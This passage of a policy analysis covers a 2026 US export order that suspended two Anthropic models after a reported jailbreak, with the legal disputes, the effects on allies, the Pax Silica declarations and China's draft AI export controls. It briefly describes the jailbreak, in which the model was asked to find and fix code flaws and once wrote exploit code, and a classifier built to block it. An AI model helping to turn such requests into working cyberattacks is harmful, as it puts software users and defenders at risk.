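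Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter. The government uses these letters to tell one company that specified exports need a licence, without publishing a rule. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote this one himself. News Times (2026) quotes the main sentence, which required a licence for exports of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". That covered a customer in Tokyo, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign engineers in San Francisco. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

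Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick loosened the order in a second letter on 26 June, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. In a third letter, dated 30 June, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported.

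| Dates | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| From 1 July | The public | Approved American organisations, with other partners to follow |

### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick's first letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Unnamed officials and David Sacks, who had previously led AI policy at the White House, made the public case for them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises Sacks's account, in which a partner trusted by both the company and the government had shown that a jailbreak could make Fable work as a cyber weapon. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly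 turned to export controls when Anthropic refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported a similar complaint from a senior official about the company's response.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to every developer.

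Anthropic added in its 30 June account that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including several of its own older models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result.

The settlement fits either account of the jailbreak, since a government might have asked for the same terms whether it was grave or trivial. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also refuses more harmless programming requests than before. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, computing power for tests and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had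 worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published. They asked when the government had first raised its concerns, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

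According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. The defence secretary, whose department was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. HSF Kramer cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI, rather than ordering it, to release its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved organisations first.

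### The legal basis and the objections

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is the government's power under ECRA to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. BIS used the same section of the Act for quantum computers in 2024. The second is a rule that lets BIS require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries.

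Those countries include China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick's order covered the whole world. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The government could have answered that a control limited to China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese agency could open an account through a company in Singapore. That would be a good reason to make Anthropic investigate its customers, but it hardly justifies barring a Canadian engineer at Anthropic from using the company's own model.

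The power to control emerging technologies comes with procedural conditions, and the House members asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice before it identified the models as an emerging technology. If it had not, they asked on what authority it had skipped those steps. The statute also requires officials to consider how far a technology has developed abroad, and if Anthropic's tests were right, a Chinese model already had the capability that had alarmed the government.

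The more fundamental objection is that using a model may not be an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner. In 2016 BIS explained that the possibility of access isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable customer sends and receives text over the internet without seeing the weights, the network's design or the source code. BIS had also treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June.

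The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign labs, including China's DeepSeek, of doing this. If answers can transfer much of a model's ability, access looks more like a transfer of the model. Harvard Law Review objects that programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule excludes object code. The strength of that analogy depends on whether distillation is easier than reconstructing a program, which no court examined.

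Congress had also been considering a bill to give BIS this power, the Remote Access Security Act. The bill, which the House passed in January 2026, would amend ECRA so that BIS could regulate foreigners' remote access to items subject to the EAR. Both Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein take the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover such access. The bill is not conclusive evidence of this, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has. It was still pending at the end of June, and even if it passed, BIS would still have to show that a model is software or technology in the legal sense. In its November rule on data centres, BIS avoided the issue by controlling chips instead of the service they provide.

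Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, under which a particular answer could be controlled technology. American law already controls the know-how for developing intrusion software, so an answer that taught a foreign customer to write such software might need a licence. But most of what people ask a model has nothing to do with hacking. To ban all foreign use on this theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not keep the dangerous answers from foreign customers, which was in dispute.

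Anthropic might have relied on an exemption for software that is already widely available, an option Harvard Law Review calls plausible. The argument would have been awkward for Anthropic because it had sold access to Fable 5 widely but had never distributed the model itself.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). It asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the order and prevent its enforcement. Legion argued that the order went beyond what ECRA allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which another statute protects from the president's emergency economic powers.

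The company said that Fable 5 was integral to building and operating its platform, which is a strong claim about a model that had been on sale for three days when the order arrived. The effect on its Canadian staff is easier to believe, because a team in two countries needs the same tools.

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so no court ruled on whether access to a model is an export. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the firm that represented Legion, discussed the dismissal on 31 July.

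A short-lived order is hard to challenge in court because a customer has little reason to continue a lawsuit once the model is available again. Anthropic had more at stake than any customer, but it chose to negotiate, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also find negotiation faster than litigation. The government could use the same legal theory again, and the next company would have no ruling to rely on.

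### Access, weights and know-how

The order mainly controlled access to the models. On any natural reading it also covered the weights, since they are the part of a model that someone could send abroad. Customers had never received the weights, so in practice this part of the order affected Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. After two weeks, the second letter exempted these employees, but only for Mythos 5.

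BIS could have required a licence for the weights alone, as the AI Diffusion Rule did, but that would not have stopped foreigners from using Fable over the internet.

The order named two models and did not cover training know-how. For 18 days, a foreign researcher at Anthropic needed a licence to use Fable 5, even for a simple task such as translating a recipe. Under the order, the same researcher could still have told a lab abroad how Anthropic had trained the model, though doing so might have breached a contract.

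| What a foreigner might obtain | Under the June order | Ways around the order |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the models | Licence needed | Using another model with similar abilities |
| The weights | Licence needed | Theft |
| Training methods and experience | Not covered | None needed |

The order was unusually effective at controlling access. Anthropic could withdraw its models worldwide within hours, without any foreign government having to agree or enforce anything, because customers had only connected to the models and never held copies. By contrast, Dutch engineers can keep old lithography machines running in China, and encryption programs could not be recalled once people had copied them.

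Substitutes weakened the order, as they had weakened the encryption controls. Anyone who wanted a model to find ordinary software flaws could use the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 or an American model that the order did not cover. A later test suggests that Mythos 5's strongest abilities were harder to replace. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that in July British and American government researchers tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model whose developer was about to publish the weights. The test used 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs programs on web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most severe result, while the best closed models did so 20 times on average. The researchers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

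A control on Mythos 5 could therefore have kept valuable abilities from hostile intelligence services. The case for covering Fable 5 was weaker because it depended on a jailbreak exposing more of those abilities than Anthropic's tests had found.

### Allies treated like any other foreign country

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, companies from 18 partner countries had been exempt from most licence requirements for model weights. The June order had no such list, so the same restrictions applied to a British hospital and a Russian intelligence agency. Woodward and Rogoyski, researchers at the University of Surrey, say that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, because the order bound Anthropic as the supplier.

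Axios reported that the loss had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank in Washington, argued that an order meant to stop attackers had hurt defenders and angered Europeans (CEPA). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British customers got no exemption.

The direct harm was probably limited. Few organisations can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and they could fall back on Anthropic's older models. Americans lost access at the same time, so allies were no worse off than American companies for the first two weeks. On 26 June, approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, which put allies at a disadvantage that remained when the order ended.

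A second order might hurt allies more than the first. HSF Kramer noted that after the first order, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If the company can reliably identify foreign users in future, it could comply with a similar order by cutting off only them. American customers, who also lost access in June, would then have less reason to oppose the order.

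The G7 leaders met at Évian, France, while the shutdown was in force. Trump and Lutnick were there on 17 June, five days after the order. The talks covered access for trusted partners but appear to have produced no public guarantee that an ally would keep it. French President Emmanuel Macron warned publicly that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

Allies gained little from what followed. Lutnick's letter of 26 June used the phrase "trusted partners", but Reddie (2026) describes those who regained access as major American firms and government agencies. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to its other American and foreign partners. Allied customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July because the government lifted the whole order, with no special terms for allies. In August Woodward and Rogoyski were still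 urging governments to seek published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies, which suggests that allies had not secured them at Évian.

### Whether allies will match the controls or hedge against them

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence, and that the United States has shown it can revoke that access within days. Attackers can still use models with downloadable weights or sign up for accounts under false pretences. An ally could therefore lose the best models for its defence while attackers use ones that are nearly as good. The argument depends on whether such an order could happen again, not on how much damage the June shutdown did. They think it could, because governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works, but they admit that they are generalising from a single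 case.

Fear of losing access might make some allies more willing to adopt American controls. South Korea adopted such controls in 2022 to win its exemption from the Russia rule. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on technology cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. In both cases, however, each government knew what it had to do and what it would get in return.

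The June order set no technical threshold that allies could copy into their own laws, and it offered them nothing in return for adopting matching controls. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control in a temporary category for newly controlled items, once it has worked out which technical features make a model dangerous. Allies could then adopt the same control, as they did with the quantum entries. European governments would also have to decide whether a model answering a customer's question counts as an export, because their current rules on electronic transfers were not written to cover this.

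So far there is little sign that other governments have matched the American order. The published summaries of the EU list that took effect in November and the British changes due on 1 December do not mention models. This is weak evidence, since governments had probably negotiated most of those additions before June.

The best precedent for building an alternative is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though it had been allied with Washington for decades. But Galileo remains useful for many years, whereas an AI model falls behind within months. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training a leading model has risen 3.5-fold each year since 2020. A single leading training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as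 Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI, which draws about 5 megawatts.

Most of the allies' spending on their own AI also predates the order. Britain set up its Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 and launched its £500 million investment phase in April 2026. The EU's plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI was already under way, and it will still rely on imported chips. The order may have strengthened political support for these programmes, but their existence is not evidence that it did.

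Governments can hedge more cheaply by keeping a copy of someone else's model. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive, and no government could switch off the copy remotely. Running the model is harder, since its developer recommends at least 64 AI chips working together. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility for running such models would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They advise governments to store the weights themselves, partly because the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models with downloadable weights.

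This kind of hedging seems more likely than either close alignment with Washington or a successful European rival to Anthropic. It costs far less than training a leading model and requires no agreement with the United States. It would also be an odd result for an American export control, because the strongest downloadable models are Chinese. CEPA says that Chinese competitors gained ground from the episode. There is still little evidence that allies have changed course, and most of it consists of warnings and recommendations. New budgets or contracts that governments explicitly linked to the June order would be stronger evidence.

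If allies train their own models, know-how will be harder to contain. A country that only runs a downloaded model learns little about how its developer trained it, but a national lab has to learn or rediscover the methods. Under the earlier formula, if each holder has a 5 percent risk of leaking a secret in a year, adding two national labs to four existing holders would lower the chance that the secret lasts the year from 81 to 74 percent.

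## Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

While Anthropic's two models were offline in June 2026, the State Department hosted foreign governments in Washington for the second Pax Silica summit. This American-led coalition, founded in December 2025, aims to secure the supply chains behind AI and to give trusted partners access to the technology. On 15 November ten of its members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, agreeing to work together to protect sensitive technologies, including knowledge. They took on no binding duties and adopted no common control list.

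### How the coalition grew

Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched the coalition. Its name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the raw material of silicon chips. Seven governments signed the founding text, the Pax Silica Declaration, on 12 December 2025: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom (Japan's Foreign Ministry, *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the "Pax Silica Summit"*, 2025). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates became the eighth and ninth signatories, according to the Hudson Institute. India signed on 20 February 2026. At that ceremony, Helberg described the partnership as a way to counter efforts that might constrain technological progress (News On AIR, *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation*, 2026).

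Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the European Union joined at the June summit. That brought the total to 24 members, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*, which relays a Financial Times report. The Commission signed for the EU (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Several of these members make neither advanced chips nor leading AI models. They fit because the coalition also deals with critical minerals, which Chile has, and with energy and manufacturing. Panama also has the canal.

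The coalition's original purpose was closer to trade promotion than to export control. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called it a "volte-face" from the AI Diffusion Rule because the founding text offers trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, with no licensing requirements attached as of March 2026. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, a Spanish analysis of the founding summit, inferred that Washington no longer thought it essential to slow its competitors and preferred to expand the markets that pay for American research. This reading fits later American policy less well, since the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June and remote access to chips in November.

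At the June summit, many governments also signed a separate declaration favouring pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. The State Department listed nearly three dozen signatories, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The timing was awkward because the signatories' own businesses could not use Fable 5 that week. A State Department representative told The National (2026) that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". That is true in general, but allies could not tell from it what they would have to do to keep their access.

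### What the ten governments agreed

The seven founders, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India signed the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), an Indian news agency report based on the State Department's release, gives the most detailed account of the text. It refers throughout to "Super Intelligence" (SI), a term American officials now use for advanced AI.

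The declaration defines two kinds of asset that the signatories mean to protect. Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials, knowledge, components, production inputs and manufacturing capabilities that are essential to AI supply chains. They qualify if their theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors could give someone a significant military or intelligence advantage, create undue economic leverage or endanger national or economic security. Critical infrastructure includes ports, transport, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories are worried about disruption and hostile control of this infrastructure, and about exposure of the data that passes through it.

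The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of their national policies against "undue access, influence or control". This was hardly new, since the founding declaration had already recognised the importance of cooperating on such enforcement in almost the same words. The San Francisco text added the shared definitions and a plan for five working groups:

| Working group | Subject |
|---|---|
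| Innovation policy | Rules that favour innovation |
| Adoption | Use of advanced AI in important parts of the economy |
| Supply chains | Cooperation across the layers of AI technology |
| Hubs | "Safe harbours" and supply chain security hubs |
| Security | Security and resilience of advanced AI |

The security group is the natural place to discuss leaks of know-how. The first two groups are meant to spread AI, which will tend to increase the number of people and companies that have know-how to leak. It is unclear from the reported descriptions whether any group will draft export controls.

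The declaration appears to contain no separate commitment on research security, which means protecting universities and laboratories against unwanted technology transfer. Its definition of sensitive technologies could cover a university's unpublished work, but it does not specify which research should stay open. It also does not change the British and American exemptions for basic research.

Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the text as political cooperation. It creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like obligations, so any specific measure will depend on later decisions. Even the Wassenaar Arrangement is more demanding, since its members undertake to control listed items and report certain refusals.

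### Whether know-how and models are covered

The declaration covers know-how. In its announcement, Israel described preventing the unauthorised transfer or leakage of technological knowledge as a central objective, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026).

It is less certain that the definition covers AI models, because the published accounts do not name models or their weights. Weights could count as software or as knowledge, and stealing a leading model's weights could certainly bring a military advantage. The definition covers what is essential to the supply chain. Companies increasingly use AI models to write software and design chips, which makes it hard to argue that a finished model is only a product of the chain.

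Unlike a control list, the definition is based on the harm that would follow if an adversary obtained the technology. It can therefore cover a training method that works equally well on large and small models, which an ordinary list entry would not cover. However, exporters cannot apply the definition, because while they can look up a chip's speed, they would have to guess whether a method gives a foreign army a significant advantage.

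The earlier example of a method that halves the computing power needed for training would probably meet the San Francisco definition. The British government has agreed that such knowledge deserves protection, but an engineer in London could generally still email the method to Beijing without a British licence.

A declaration alone therefore does not make the method less likely to leak. Even if Britain and Singapore later controlled it effectively, it could still leak through Paris, and France did not sign the declaration.

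### Who signed and who did not

Six of the ten signatories, including the United States, belong to Wassenaar. Far fewer had matched the recent American controls on quantum and chip technology, as a country must to qualify for licence exception IEC. The table compares the other nine signatories, and its last column shows which of them the AI Diffusion Rule treated as close partners in January 2025.

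| Partner | Wassenaar member | Eligible for IEC for any item, December 2024 | Close partner under the Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | No | No |
| Israel | No | No | No |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qatar | No | No | No |
| Singapore | No | No | No |
| South Korea | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes |

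Fourteen countries had qualified for the exception by adopting matching controls, but only three of them signed. The other eleven are Canada, New Zealand, Norway and eight EU members. Most of the partners that signed had not qualified for the exception on any item.

No EU member signed on 15 November, and neither did Taiwan, home of TSMC. Open Magazine reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week, but it was unclear in early December whether they had. The Netherlands' signature would matter most for hardware, because ASML is based there. But the Dutch government was fighting the MATCH Act in those weeks, which gave it a reason to be wary of an American text about enforcement. The Commission's signature would have limited legal effect on its own, since national authorities decide on European export licences.

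Technology might reach China through several of the signatories. Singapore is a trading hub, and four days after it signed, an American rule took effect that requires licences for advanced chips going there, because of the risk of diversion. The rule, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, lets the commerce secretary add other countries to its list after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The State Department, which runs Pax Silica, therefore cannot promise members that they will stay off the list, and might not be consulted. The United Arab Emirates is also a trading hub, and the Carnegie Endowment says the country has increasingly worked with China to build up its AI capacity.

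Including these countries makes sense because modestly better controls in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates could prevent more leaks than even stricter controls in Japan. The risk is that these countries will get the technology through Pax Silica first and tighten their controls later or not at all.

### The American case and the Chinese criticism

According to Open Magazine, Helberg argues that no government can protect the whole chip supply chain by itself, because one country may have the design skills while a second builds the manufacturing equipment and a third handles the shipping. The State Department says the declaration gives the partners "a common baseline" and a way to act on their principles. The coalition has one clear advantage over Wassenaar because Russia is not a member and cannot block its decisions. It also includes governments, such as Qatar's, that have never belonged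 to Wassenaar.

The argument is stronger for ports and machines than for knowledge. Ten governments that control a supply chain can block exports of a part, and the buyer has to find another source. But they cannot withhold a training method that a Chinese lab already knows or can work out itself.

The Chinese government objects to the coalition as a bloc. In the transcript *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*, Mao called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and opposed drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groupings. The declaration does not name China, but few observers doubted that it was about China. Jiji Press, in *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026), read it as a message to Beijing ahead of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that week in Shenzhen.

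Mao's answer was mild compared with what another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said a day later about the American chip rule that covers Singapore. Guo accused the United States of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said that China would do what was necessary to safeguard its rights, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026*. The two answers suggest that Beijing, too, feared a licensing rule more than the declaration, though Chinese diplomats may simply have wanted calm before the summit.

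The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily made the economic argument at greater length. Its *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) maintains that forcing China out of supply chains would raise costs, slow development and deprive other countries' companies of an important market. It also cites an Associated Press report that American export controls had helped China's own chipmakers grow. These are serious objections to export controls, and ASML and Lam Research have made similar ones. But they apply only weakly to a text that imposes no controls, and the newspaper itself calls the coalition's principles "feeble".

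According to a CSIS report, many middle powers are "joining everything" rather than choosing sides on AI regulation. If so, a signature is poor evidence that a government will turn away Chinese customers. Kazakhstan, which joined Pax Silica in June, is also in a customs union with Russia.

### Money and follow-through

In January the Elcano Royal Institute observed that the founding declaration had no mechanism for carrying it out. The five working groups are meant to provide one, but in November they were still proposals.

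The funding is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to allocate $250 million in foreign aid to a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), an article in the small American outlet Bureaucracy Times, could not establish from public records how much of this money Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. A Senate committee has asked the department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica, but the request was not yet law.

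The most concrete project is the "Silicon Highway", a system for checking cargo that would start in Panama. Shippers would verify consignments cryptographically, software would assess the risk of each one, and approved cargo would pass through faster. The State Department accepted applications from 12 to 20 August and described a commitment of up to $50 million, although the public listing gave the programme's total funding as $0. Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed award by 17 November, but it cautions that one may have been made. The system would check only cargo, so it could catch smuggled chips but not a training method sent by email.

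Pax Silica projects also need local consent. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. The protests concern land and data centres more than export law, but where the coalition cannot build, it has less investment to offer in return for cooperation.

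### What would show that it had become a system of controls

The best early sign of coordination would be new entries in the members' own control lists, with matching wording and dates, while more signatures would show little. Outsiders could spot new entries even if the working groups published nothing, as they spotted the matching quantum controls. Singapore could quickly make a real change by adding model weights or a class of training know-how to its control list, because its law already covers electronic transfers of listed technology.

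Members would also have to stop undercutting one another. If the United Arab Emirates refused to let a company send controlled know-how to Shenzhen, it would need to tell Singapore and Japan before the buyer sought it from companies there. The recent parallel controls apparently include no such notices.

BIS could also extend licence exception IEC to South Korea or India after they matched its list, or drop the special licence requirement for Singapore once officials there had dealt with diversion. Either step would show that members received specific benefits for adopting specific controls. After the G7 talks in June, allies still had no public guarantee of access to American models, and the San Francisco Declaration does not appear to have given them one.

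Enforcement would be the hardest evidence to fake, because governments often announce controls that they lack the staff or the will to apply. A prosecution in Singapore or Dubai for emailing a controlled method abroad would show that the local authorities could detect such a transfer and would punish it under their own law. By early December 2026, less than three weeks after the declaration, no signatory appeared to have brought a case or adopted a control that it attributed to the declaration.

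## China's controls on AI technology and their reach abroad

On 16 October 2026, a month before ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its science ministry proposed to control 23 AI technologies. None of the ten governments had adopted control-list entries of this kind for AI know-how. China has never belonged to Wassenaar and needed no other government's consent. The ministries made companies start registering certain exports of these technologies the same day. A year earlier, MOFCOM had claimed authority over foreign products made with Chinese rare earths or Chinese know-how, in rules that closely resemble American rules on foreign-made products.

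### The draft catalogue

China controls technology under two sets of laws. The Export Control Law of 2020 covers dual-use goods and know-how. A separate catalogue, which MOFCOM has revised from time to time since 2001, covers know-how whether or not it has a military use. Nobody may export technologies that the catalogue prohibits, and exporting those it restricts requires a licence (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*). Companies may export other technologies without a licence but must register the contract.

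In August 2020, while the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, MOFCOM expanded the catalogue to cover algorithms that recommend content to individual users. ByteDance then needed a Chinese licence to include its algorithm in a sale.

MOFCOM's *Announcement No. 48* (2026) proposes 40 additions. Of these, 23 are for AI and cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Another 12 are for solar power and 5 are for biomedicine. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26.

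The prohibited AI technologies include the use of AI to generate and mutate malicious code. According to Wallstreetcn's *Two Ministries Plan to Ban or Restrict Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026), they also include models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists design methods for AI chips with stacked components.

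China's draft controls would restrict exports of AI technology for finding software flaws and of large models with more than 2 trillion parameters (weights), according to Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026). For these models, the draft covers the weights, source code and architecture, as well as know-how for training and running them. It therefore covers training methods, which the AI Diffusion Rule left out.

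A parameter count is easier to check than the American measure, but it is a cruder guide to a model's ability. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token of training text, a model with 1.9 trillion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens takes about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and one with 2.1 trillion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵. The Chinese threshold would cover only the second model, whereas the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have covered only the first. A developer could also stay under the Chinese threshold by training a slightly smaller model for longer, using much the same methods.

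The public could comment until 15 November. China appears not to have published a final catalogue by 5 December, so the licence requirements and prohibitions for AI were still proposals.

### The registration duty already in force

The duty to register took effect on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It also covers exports that had begun but were not complete. Before exporting a technology on the draft list, a company must enter the parties, the destination, the technology, its purpose and its expected price in a MOFCOM system. The announcement requires registration in three situations: when ownership of the technology is transferred abroad, when Chinese technology is licensed for use abroad, and when the technology's owner or actual controller changes to someone outside China. MOFCOM can add others by notice.

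This last power resembles the American "is-informed" letter, but MOFCOM's notice would only require a company to register, not to obtain a licence, and the announcement does not make registration conditional on approval. Companies must judge whether their technology is on the list, so an honest mistake about a vaguely described method could leave a transfer unrecorded. Even so, MOFCOM will learn which Chinese methods foreigners are buying before it settles the final list. BIS has never had such information about American training methods.

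The three named situations all concern ownership or licences. None clearly covers hiring, such as when a researcher leaves a Hangzhou lab for a job in London.

### Open models and remote access

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so a strict catalogue could have ended one of the country's most successful exports. The draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. For future releases it offers an automatic licence, which MOFCOM's spokesperson described in an interview as nearly immediate (ifeng, *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Catalogue*, 2026). Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, would stay available if its developer published them before the catalogue took effect, but a successor of the same size would need an automatic licence first. Prohibited technologies presumably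 could not be published at all, because no licence is available for them.

The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the outflow but is not doing so. This is a fair reading of the automatic licence, which places little burden on developers today but gives officials a step at which they could later refuse. Early practice is consistent with her view. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.3 model while the draft was out for comment.

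China's position on remote use is the opposite of the one in the American order against Anthropic. The spokesperson said the controls apply when restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Serving foreign customers through an app, a website or a programming interface does not count as a transfer, nor does putting a lightweight version on a customer's device. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad is covered, though a Chinese company that uses its own overseas cloud can get an automatic licence. MOFCOM's approach lets Chinese companies keep earning money from foreign users, but it does not stop those users from distilling the models.

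The spokesperson also said that the controls do not cover products made with listed technologies. The draft therefore has no direct product rule. The published explanation does not require a foreign recipient to ask MOFCOM before passing a method on, though a supplier's licence or contract might. The draft would give members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025, easier terms for exports that serve joint projects and training.

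### The rare-earth rules of October 2025

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are used in powerful magnets. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90 percent of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). That share gave MOFCOM leverage over foreign manufacturers similar to the leverage the United States has over chip factories.

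On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM announced that foreign companies would need a licence from it for some sales between countries outside China. The rule would cover listed Chinese rare-earth items, as well as listed products made abroad, such as magnets, if Chinese rare-earth materials made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. It would also cover listed items made abroad with Chinese know-how for mining, smelting, magnet-making or recycling, even if they contained nothing from China.

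Like the American de minimis rule, the content test measures controlled content as a share of a product's value, but its limit is much lower. A German company selling $1 million worth of magnets would come under Chinese law if the magnets contained $1,000 of listed Chinese material. Under the general American rule, controlled American content would have to exceed $250,000.

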